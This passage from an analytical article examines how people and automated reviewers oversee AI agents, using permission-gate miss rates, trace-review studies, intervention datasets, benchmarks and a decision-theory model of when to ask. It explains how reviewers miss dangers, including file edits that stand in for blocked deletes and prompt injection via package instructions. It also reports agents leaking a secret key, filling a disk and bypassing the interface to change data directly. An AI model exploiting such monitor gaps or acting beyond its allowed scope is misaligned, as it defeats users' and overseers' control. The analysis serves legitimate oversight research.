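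More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, running untrusted code, and skipping checks on shared systems. The reviewer must also decide whether the user authorised the action, and it treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation because the job might belong to someone else.

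When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer way rather than work around the block. It often does this without the user's help. Otherwise it can ask the user for approval. After repeated blocks, the permission prompts return, or, if the agent is running without an interface, the program shuts it down. Since August, the reviewer has also been designed never to approve certain kinds of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

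The user therefore regains control mainly when the reviewer objects to an action. If the reviewer wrongly allows an action, the user gets no prompt and can stop it only if they happen to be watching.

A block can also be a false alarm. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block, and cites this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But if the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, about one in ten sessions of 26 harmless calls would include a block. Gusto's false-block rate may be lower, but we can't tell from the 10% alone whether the reviewer stopped anything dangerous.

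### How often it misses

Published miss rates for the reviewer range from about 6% to 81%. The highest comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test using 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk unclear.

| Dangerous actions tested | Published | Share missed |
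|---|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data | March 2026 | 5.7% |
| 52 real cases of an agent going too far | March 2026 | 17% |
| Actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | April 2026 | 81% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | August 2026 | 7% |
| Commands shown to the paid testers | August 2026 | 11% |

The rates in the table depend mostly on how difficult the test was, and the reviewer also changed between March and August. Anthropic considers the 17% its most honest March figure because those were mistakes its own staff had encountered. But 17% of 52 is only about nine cases, which gives a Wilson interval of 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite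 the change history.

Ji and colleagues found a different weakness, which is that the reviewer never sees edits inside the project folder. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions they examined that changed something. An agent that can't delete something with the usual command may get the same effect by editing a file. Among the 160 actions the reviewer did examine, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones, so the unseen edits aren't the main reason for the high miss rate. Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they made their own requests ambiguous on purpose.

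Some dangers don't appear in the text of a command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command for rebuilding a program. The instructions for "clean" are in a separate file, so the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. An automated reviewer that sees only the command can't tell which it will delete, and neither can a person reading a permission prompt, however carefully.

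Wu and colleagues' solution, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project without internet access. It records the consequences, such as deleted files or attempts to send data, and passes them to a separate model that decides whether to keep or undo the result. On 682 tasks with a risk of harm, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing approaches. On 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool, it occurred in 7.8% with Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% with the existing approaches. Caper wrongly blocked 1% of matching harmless tasks. The six approaches included Claude Code's auto mode, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so their results don't measure the version that Anthropic's customers use.

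Willison worries about a similar hidden danger. A package's instructions might tell the agent to fetch files before running the tests, using a tool that secretly sends the user's data elsewhere. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this and wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

Those claims rest on a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated reviewer. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Nearly all the resistance in this test therefore came from the models themselves, which left auto mode's reviewer very little to catch.

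### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two approaches in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database.

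The comparison can't prove that auto mode reduced harm, because it includes only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and six in each contain serious harm. If the safety system flags those six and 89 harmless sessions in manual mode, the harm rate among flagged sessions is 6 in 95, or 6.3%. If it flags the six and 244 harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate is 6 in 250, or 2.4%. These would match the published percentages, even though both modes were equally dangerous. This could happen if the safety system often flags sessions in which the reviewer has just blocked an action.

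Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. Manual-mode sessions may have involved little manual approval, because many users have written broad rules that let commands run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, which might reduce harm even if its reviewer were no better than a person at judging commands.

A fairer test would assign users to a mode at random and check a random sample of all their sessions, flagged or not.

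### Checking an agent's finished work

The paid testers had to judge one command at a time, but people often check an agent's work only at the end, using its trace, a record of the steps it took and its reasons for them. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, in which twelve people mostly failed to work out the price of aquarium passes, success depended heavily on the task. One of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket went wrong, compared with five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes.

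A second study with twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, tested whether a better summary of the trace would help. The participants judged finished answers using a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with citations, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But the participants' comments suggest that the flowchart did badly because people often accepted a wrong answer when the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process without the details where it went wrong.

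A third study compared an improved checklist, linked to the relevant parts of the trace, with the ordinary trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. Their accuracy was 77.1% with the checklist and 72.9% without it, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

The catch rate, calculated from the published averages, didn't change. Participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers both with and without the checklist. The two extra correct judgements came from people no longer rejecting right answers.

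People found errors faster with the checklist, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. Both differences are uncertain because the study was small. The checklist may have raised confidence in wrong answers because it repeated the agent's own account of what it had done, so it could show a green tick beside a requirement that the agent hadn't met.

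Under favourable conditions, these participants caught just over half the mistakes, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. They were told to look for errors, had several minutes for each answer, and weren't trying to finish another job at the same time. Half the answers were wrong, so suspicion was often justified. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had used agents before.

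### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

A web page can also be designed to mislead. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied dark patterns, designs that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. They built 16 test websites, each with a different dark pattern. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight.

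The supervision was simulated. Participants watched a recording of Operator and could pause the video or skip the rest if they disagreed with what Operator was doing. Letting the video continue counted as approval.

Averaged across the 16 designs, people avoided the dark pattern 85% of the time when they supervised an agent, compared with 72% when they worked alone. The paper's text describes an improvement on 14 of the 16 designs, but its table shows higher avoidance rates on ten, ties at 100% on four and lower rates on two. Only about eleven people faced each design in each condition, so one person's choice could change a result by about nine percentage points.

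Much of the success seems to have come from the agent. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With a supervisor, the average avoidance rate was 98% on those 11 but only 54% on the other five, where human oversight mattered most. That was still higher than the 33% for people who faced the same five without the agent.

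| Where Operator had stopped to ask | People alone | People supervising |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| A confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to share personal information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| An account presented as compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |

Supervisors who avoided a trick had not always noticed it. Participants often ended the task because the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and the researchers counted this as avoidance. Ending the task protects the user but leaves the job undone. In the questionnaires, people reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone.

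Tang and colleagues blame this partly on "attentional tunnelling", in which supervisors watch what the agent is doing and ignore the rest of the page. One participant hadn't seen the products that the agent didn't choose. The display may have made this worse, because it put the agent's written plan beside the web page, and eight participants described switching between the two. Thirteen had to guess why the agent was making its choices.

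### Approval fatigue and automation complacency

These experiments fit older ideas about why people miss problems. One is habituation, the tendency to respond less to something that keeps appearing without consequence, which partly explains approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, summarises earlier research on browser warnings and security messages. That research found that people can pay less attention to a warning they see repeatedly, and that its presentation also affects how they respond.

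Ignoring prompts can be a reasonable way to save time. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, and reading each carefully takes ten seconds. The user would spend nearly three hours reading for every dangerous command they came across. That is well worth the time if the command would destroy a company's database, but not if the mistake would take twenty minutes to repair. The prompts often look much the same in both cases, though.

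Automation complacency means failing to check a system because it usually works, and it can happen without a stream of prompts. A pilot may stop checking an autopilot that has flown correctly for years, especially while busy with something else. A good supervisor has to avoid both excessive reliance on automation, which human-factors researchers call "misuse", and the rejection of useful automation, which they call "disuse".

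Approval fatigue could explain the falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, but so could ordinary tiredness, which would also increase over a session. Complacency better explains the mistakes in the trace studies, where people judged only a few answers and weren't worn down by repeated prompts. In the first of those studies, one participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

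Complacency only partly explains the results from the manipulative websites. Participants accepted most of the agent's choices without much thought, but they almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order. Such requests were rare and came at moments that obviously mattered, which suggests that people can still pay attention to prompts if there aren't too many. However, the poor results on the five difficult designs show that paying attention isn't always enough.

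Warning people about the risks may not help much either. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that most were very or extremely concerned about problems such as leaked secrets and unsafe commands. Yet 70% of those who knew of an incident or worrying practice often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Developers who use agents more may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions without reading them, so the knowledge itself probably doesn't make people careless. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

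## Task studies: when users take over, and what benchmarks leave out

The people in those experiments could approve, reject or stop an agent's work, but they rarely did any of the work themselves. In other studies, the user shares a browser with the agent and can take control at any point. These studies show when people take over, how much of the work they then do, and whether they give control back.

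### 400 tasks shared between people and an agent

Guo and colleagues collected the CowCorpus dataset for their study of web agents, published in February 2026. Twenty people each did 20 tasks with an agent, for a total of 400 tasks and over 4,200 steps. Everyone did the same ten standard tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and chose the other ten themselves.

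The participants used a browser extension that Ou, Huq and colleagues had introduced in *CowPilot* (2025). It highlights the agent's next action on the page, explains the reason for it, and carries it out after five seconds unless the user objects. A user who objects can work on the page directly, then press "resume" to let the agent continue. Researchers can't tell from the log whether a user who didn't object agreed with the action or wasn't paying attention.

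People took fewer steps on the tasks they had chosen, averaging 0.9 to the agent's 6.1, than on the standard tasks, where they averaged 1.6 to the agent's 7.1. This may be because 58% of the chosen tasks only involved looking something up, such as the price of a car, so a wrong click did little damage.

The published totals don't match these averages. Guo and colleagues count 1,476 human steps, or 35% of all steps, while the averages imply only about 500, or 16%. The larger number may include raw clicks and keystrokes that the software later merged, but that is a guess.

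The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date. Participants could attempt a task up to three times and submit the attempt they preferred, so the results probably leave out some of the agent's worst performances.

### Four measures, worked on one order

Frequency is how often users step in, and intensity is how much they do when they step in. Guo and colleagues add measures of when users step in and whether they hand control back.

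Suppose a user asks the agent to order a birthday card. The agent opens a shop's website, searches for cards and opens one (steps 1 to 3). She doesn't like it, so she goes back and opens a funnier one (steps 4 and 5). The agent adds it to the basket, opens the basket and starts the checkout (steps 6 to 8). She then types her address and places the order (steps 9 and 10).

| Measure | Formula | Result |
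|---|---|---|
| Frequency | intervention events / all steps | 2 / 10 = 20% |
| Intensity | human steps / agent steps | 4 / 6 = 67% |
| Position | average of t/T over the human steps | (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.7 |
| Handback rate | events after which the agent acts again / all events | 1 / 2 = 50% |

Here t is the step's position in the task and T is the total number of steps. For a user with several tasks, each sum includes all of the tasks before the division, so longer tasks usually count for more.

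The position of 0.7 is a little misleading because it averages two separate takeovers, one near the middle and one at the end, and the agent was in control at step 7. The handback rate counts the user keeping control after step 10 the same as giving up on the agent, although the user kept control only because the task was over. Users who prefer to place orders themselves will therefore tend to have a low handback rate, however well the agent works. For a user who never steps in, position and handback rate are both undefined, because both would require dividing by zero.

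### Different users, different rates

Guo and colleagues used the four measures to sort their participants into groups.

| Style | How often they step in | When | Whether they hand back control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | – | – |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Usually |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Takeover | Not often | Late | Seldom |

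"Takeover" is a slightly confusing label, since people in the hands-on and collaborative groups also take over. The takeover group differs in tending to finish the task without the agent.

The sorting method, k-means clustering, divides data into however many groups the researcher requests, in this case four. With 20 participants, the groups average only five people each. The participants did differ from one another, but another 20 people might not fall into the same four types.

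The participants did the same standard tasks with the same agent, but some stepped in constantly while others just watched. A company with mostly hands-off customers could therefore report a much lower intervention rate than a competitor selling an identical agent to hands-on customers.

People gave three kinds of reasons for stepping in. Sometimes the agent had made a mistake, such as choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for the product, or was repeating an action that didn't work. Sometimes the agent went against the user's wishes, either because it ignored a stated limit such as "under $100" or because the user hadn't mentioned a preference. Sometimes the website caused the problem, because agents struggled with drop-down menus and with captchas, the puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. A few users also took over before anything had gone wrong, because the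 agent had failed at the same task earlier.

### Predicting when a user will step in

If a model could predict these moments, the agent could pause at them and otherwise leave the user alone. Guo and colleagues tested this by giving models the task history, a screenshot, the page's structure and the agent's proposed action, then having them choose between asking the user and continuing. People had stepped in at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set. The set excluded the hands-off group, whose members never stepped in.

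The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Times it asked | Real interventions found | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 of 37 | 85.3% |
| Always ask | 251 | 37 of 37 | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 8 of 37 | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 95 | 21 of 37 | 64.1% |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 16 | 8 of 37 | 85.3% |

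The trained Gemma model had the same accuracy as never asking, because its eight unnecessary requests offset its eight correct ones. It found no more interventions than GPT-4o but made far fewer requests, so the training seems to have helped mostly by reducing false alarms. Gemini found more than half the interventions but also made 74 unnecessary requests.

The paper's headline improvement of 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points sounds much better than this because it compares two trained models with their untrained versions, which did worse than never asking. Untrained Gemma was right at 24% of steps because it would have asked at 221 of the 251.

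Guo and colleagues also score the timing of requests. For each real intervention, their "perfect timing score" is

σ(c − 0.2 Σd²) / σ(1),

where c is 1 if the model asks at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise, d is the distance in steps from each earlier false alarm to the real intervention, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A perfect prediction scores 1. Trained Gemma averaged 0.303 and untrained Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.293, so training made little difference to the best available score. The published values also can't come from this formula alone. A model that never asks has c = 0 and no false alarms, which gives 0.5/0.73, or about 0.68, but the paper gives it 0.

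A bigger problem for safety is that the models learn when people did step in, rather than when they should have. If participants overlooked a mistake, the model learns from their data that continuing was correct. It could then make fewer unnecessary requests and still miss the same errors as its users. Whether an agent should ask also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which these data don't record.

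Guo and colleagues put their trained models into a working agent, which asked for help only at the predicted moments. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original 20 participants had rated CowPilot, but only four of the sixteen had used both versions. They also rated their experience rather than the agent's results, and people may well prefer an agent that interrupts them less even if it makes more mistakes.

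### A small amount of help

In the original CowPilot study, Ou and colleagues measured how much users added to an agent's success on 27 tasks from WebArena, a collection of imitation websites for testing agents. Three of the authors acted as the users, so they knew the software unusually well.

| Who did the task | Success | Agent steps | Human steps | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 | 0 |
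| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 8B and a person | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 | 1.15 |
| A person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 | – |

With GPT-4o, people did 15.2% of the steps and success nearly doubled. They also took far fewer steps than when they worked alone, but they still had to watch the agent's steps, and taking fewer steps doesn't necessarily save time. In CowCorpus, an average standard task took 117 seconds, and participants controlled the browser for only 24 of them. They gave a neutral 4.05 out of 7 when asked whether CowPilot had made them faster.

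The lead over a person working alone (95% versus 89%) is less certain, because it amounts to about five attempts out of 81 if each author did all 27 tasks.

Switching from GPT-4o to Llama 8B, a much smaller and weaker model, raised the frequency of takeovers only from about 10% to 13%, but raised intensity from 18% to 87%, meaning that people had far more to do when they stepped in. They were also less successful with Llama's help than without it.

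*Magentic-UI* (2025), which introduced the agent of that name, reports similar gains from even less help, but with simulated users, which were language models told to respond as a person would. The agent ran on GPT-4o and attempted 162 questions from GAIA, a set of research puzzles that often require browsing the web. It answered 30.3% correctly on its own. When it could consult a stronger model, o4-mini, it answered 42.6% correctly and asked for help in 4.3% of tasks. When the simulated user was another copy of GPT-4o with private notes about each question, the agent answered 51.9% correctly and asked for help in 10% of tasks.

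Besides responding to those requests for help, the simulated users commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer whenever the agent failed to give one. The version with notes supplied the answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29 questions. The total improvement was about 35 questions, so a large part of it may have come from the simulated user answering the questions itself. Its notes included a human-written plan that often contained the answer. The researchers told it not to reveal answers, but it still did so in 6% of the tasks where the agent gave the final answer.

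*Magentic-UI* presents these gains as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in whenever they like. But they can also get bored, misread the page or know nothing about the subject, so the benefit could just as easily be smaller.

The paper includes interviews with twelve real users, apparently from the same sessions in which people misjudged the price of aquarium passes. Half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, but several wanted to approve payments. Five wanted the agent to ask more questions when the task was vague. One said that watching the agent the whole time would defeat its purpose, which is a fair objection to any study that relies on constant watching.

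### Why a benchmark score isn't an intervention rate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. Most benchmarks for agents test unattended work, so they leave out the user. *Magentic-UI*, for example, had no user in its ordinary benchmark runs and could approve every action automatically.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that its agent scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. In an example task, the prompt gives the agent full authority to act and includes the sentence "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation."

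This instruction makes sense for a test, because an agent that waited for an answer would never finish. But OpenAI trained the product, Operator, to ask before placing an order or sending an email, required users to watch it on sensitive websites such as email, and had it refuse banking transactions. The OSWorld score therefore measures how the agent performed under conditions that OpenAI did not offer its customers.

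A score of this kind measures how often unattended work finishes correctly, but no fixed rule converts it into an intervention rate. When Ou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama, unattended failures rose from 52% to 96% of tasks, while takeovers rose from 0.73 to 1.15 per task. The relationship depends on whether users notice a failure and think it worth fixing, and on how much they do each time they step in. An agent can also fail without anyone stepping in, or finish a task that an impatient user would have interrupted.

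The score also doesn't reflect how serious a failure is. An agent that saves a file under the wrong name and one that deletes the folder both get zero for the task.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Running each task only once can give a misleading measure of how well an agent works unattended. When OpenAI asked its agent ten times to find a concert hall in London, the agent succeeded three times. With a more detailed version of the request, it succeeded eight times.

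In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026), an agent using GPT-5 attempted each OSWorld task ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on roughly 42%.

The benchmark measures reliability with "pass^k", the probability that k runs of a task all succeed. If a task succeeds in c of n test runs, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For a task with eight successes in ten runs, the estimate with k = 3 is C(8, 3) / C(10, 3) = 56/120, or 47%. The overall score is the average of these estimates across all tasks.

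GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of runs and solved 45.4% of tasks in all three attempts. If every task had the same 57.6% chance of success, it would have solved only 19% in all three. So the agent solves some tasks reliably, fails others nearly every time, and has mixed results on many more.

The tasks in between are the most awkward to supervise. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, it has about an even chance of succeeding three times in a row. A user who stops checking after three good results will miss, on average, one failure in every five runs.

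Much of the inconsistency comes from vague instructions. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to make the requirements explicit. In separate tests with the original wording, the agent could retry a failed task up to five times. In some of these tests it learned only that it had failed, and in others a simulated user also explained what had gone wrong.

| Tasks solved in all three runs | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
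|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries without an explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

This fits CowCorpus, where users often stepped in because they had left something out of the request. But real users would probably give worse help than the table suggests. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote the clearer instructions using the program that scores the task, and the simulated user also had information from the scoring. Someone who wants a spreadsheet tidied has no such list of requirements, and may not know what they want until they see the result.

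Clear instructions don't completely remove the problem, either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also became less reliable when the researchers made cosmetic changes to the computer's display without changing the tasks. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

### Full and partial success on OSWorld 2.0

Agents have improved a great deal on the original OSWorld since OpenAI's 38.1%. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on a corrected version of that benchmark. It also introduces a much harder benchmark of 108 tasks, such as preparing an expenses claim from emails, receipts and bank records. These tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for a typical task on the original.

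The new benchmark has two scores. Binary accuracy counts a task only if the agent gets everything right. Each task has about 27 requirements, and partial accuracy gives credit for individual requirements, averaged over all tasks. The June 2026 results below show each model in its best published setting, and newer models may do better.

| Model | Completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
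| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

The two scores can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but completes fewer tasks. With only 108 tasks, small gaps are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The best result is about 22 completed tasks, with a Wilson interval of 14% to 29%.

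An agent with a partial score of 54.8% doesn't necessarily save its user 54.8% of the work. If an expenses claim meets 26 of 27 requirements but has the wrong total, the user has to find the error before fixing it, which may mean checking the whole claim. Nobody finishes the incomplete tasks in this benchmark, so neither score shows how much human effort finishing them would take.

The benchmark lets the agent ask the user some questions, but only six of the 108 tasks are designed to test whether it asks when it should. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests another agent design on the same tasks, also simulates the user, using the same model that runs the agent. When information was missing, agents often guessed. In weaker runs of a task involving a visa document, the agent submitted an incomplete application when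 it could have asked for the missing financial evidence.

Agents also caused problems while making progress. One uploaded a project to a code-sharing site along with a secret key, and another filled a computer's disk with audio files although it had noticed that space was short. In about a third of 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the user interface, for example by changing data directly. A supervisor watching the screen could easily miss such an action and so not step in.

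## Decision theory: how often an agent should ask

Few people can watch an agent for hours, and those who try still miss mistakes. The agent could instead work alone and stop to ask at certain points. It could pick those points using decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, by weighing the burden of each question against the loss it is likely to prevent.

### When a question is worth its cost

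Suppose an agent is about to buy something for its user. Let p be the chance that the purchase is wrong, L the loss if it is, and u the share of that loss that the user can't recover, for example through a refund. Let d be the catch rate, here the chance that the user stops a wrong purchase when asked, and c the cost of asking.

If the agent buys without asking, the expected loss is p × L × u. If it asks first, the expected loss falls to p × L × u × (1 − d), but the user pays c every time, including when nothing is wrong. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

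p × L × u × d > c.

In an illustrative case, 1% of purchases are wrong, half of the loss is unrecoverable, and a check takes ten seconds, which costs 8.3 cents if the user's time is worth $30 an hour. A user who catches 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's paid testers did, benefits from being asked when the possible loss is above about $123. For a user who catches 90%, the threshold is about $19. The 13.6% comes from coding prompts, and someone looking at a product and a price might do much better.

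The unrecoverable share of a loss should include the time the user spends undoing the mistake. If returning a $100 order takes 20 minutes of the user's time, worth $10, that $10 is unrecoverable. When a mistake takes almost no time or money to undo, asking is rarely worthwhile, even if the mistake is likely. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, which would help users focus on the ones that aren't.

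The inequality also leaves out correct actions that users refuse. If users refuse 1% of correct purchases and each refusal causes $5 of extra work, the average cost of a question rises by about 5 cents, and the break-even points rise to about $195 and $30.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz applied this kind of reasoning to software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and used that estimate to choose between doing nothing, asking, and opening the calendar to fill in an appointment.

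The value of acting, asking or doing nothing depends on whether the user wants help. Suppose that acting is worth 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, asking is worth 0.9 if they do and 0.7 if they don't, and doing nothing is worth 0.3 if they do and 0.8 if they don't. To maximize expected value, the program should do nothing if the probability that the user wants help is below 14%, ask if it is between 14% and 87.5%, and act if it is higher. If the user is busy with something else, unwanted actions become more annoying, so the threshold for acting rises.

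An agent can also ask a question to get information it lacks. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents ask before acting, distinguishes asking for permission to delete a file from asking which of two files the user means. The second kind of question probably has a much higher catch rate, because the user has to give an answer and can't just click "approve".

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such an answer is worth. The agent estimates how good its best choice would be after each possible answer, averages these values weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the value of its best choice now. It asks only if the difference exceeds the penalty for asking. Suppose an agent booking a flight has no idea whether its user prefers a window or an aisle seat. If only aisle seats are left, the answer can't change the booking, so the question is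 worth nothing, but an agent that considered only its own uncertainty would still ask.

In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers set the penalty for asking a question themselves, so the tests don't measure how much a real interruption burdens the user.

That cost depends partly on what else the user is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, with separate costs for notifying the person, answering the question and waiting for the answer. An agent can also search for the missing information itself. If there is a 60% chance that a specification appears in old orders, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The next search's chance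 falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, so at some point it makes sense to stop searching and ask.

Their model also shows that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because it can do that work while it waits. No rule that scores each question separately always gives the best order, because answering one question delays all the others. In 864 artificial cases, their method for coordinating questions reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. The method assumes that the agents know all the probabilities and that people always answer correctly.

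### Asking more and catching less

The catch rate also varies. In Anthropic's experiment, it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. For the purchase above, that drop would raise the break-even loss from $98 to $333.

If the prompts themselves cause the decline, an unnecessary prompt costs more than the time it takes. Suppose the agent will later transfer $10,000, with the same 1% chance of error and half the loss unrecoverable, so the expected loss is $50. A fall from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts is about a quarter of a percentage point per prompt. Each extra prompt before the transfer therefore adds about 12 cents to the expected loss, on top of the 8.3 cents of time.

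In a hypothetical session of 100 actions, ten are risky, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and 90 are routine, each with a 0.1% chance. On average, 100 such sessions contain 109 mistakes. The example assumes that the catch rate falls steadily from 17% at the first prompt to 5% at the fiftieth and then stays there, and that the risky actions are spread evenly through the session.

| Policy | Prompts per session | Average catch rate | Mistakes caught in 100 sessions | Time spent checking |
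|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about risky actions | 10 | 15.9% | 16 | 2.8 hours |
| Ask about every action | 100 | 8.0% | 9 | 28 hours |

Asking about everything takes ten times as long and catches about half as many mistakes, because the user answers dozens of routine prompts before reaching most of the risky ones.

This depends on the agent knowing which actions are risky. If all 100 actions were equally likely to be wrong, asking about ten would catch only 1.6% of the mistakes, while asking about all of them would catch 8%. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly concludes, from simulations with an assumed level of fatigue, that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

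Asking more often can reduce safety even when every action is equally risky, if more prompts make people less careful with all of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the system refers more actions for review, and finds that safety is highest when the system refers only some of its actions. If doubling the number of prompts cuts the catch rate by more than half, the reviewer catches fewer mistakes in total. For example, someone who reviews 50 prompts a day and catches 20% of the mistakes in them would catch a fifth fewer mistakes in total at 100 prompts a day if their catch rate fell to 8%.

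*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of a similar decline over months. It studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on individual lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

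Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, reviewers would approve more of it and find less to comment on.

People may get worse at checking as agents get better. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security staff also miss more when targets are rare, and the effect is hard to reduce. Reading a command is different from searching an image, but if people also miss more agent errors when those errors are rarer, p and d fall together. Halving the error rate would then more than halve the value of asking.

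### Where to put checks in a long task

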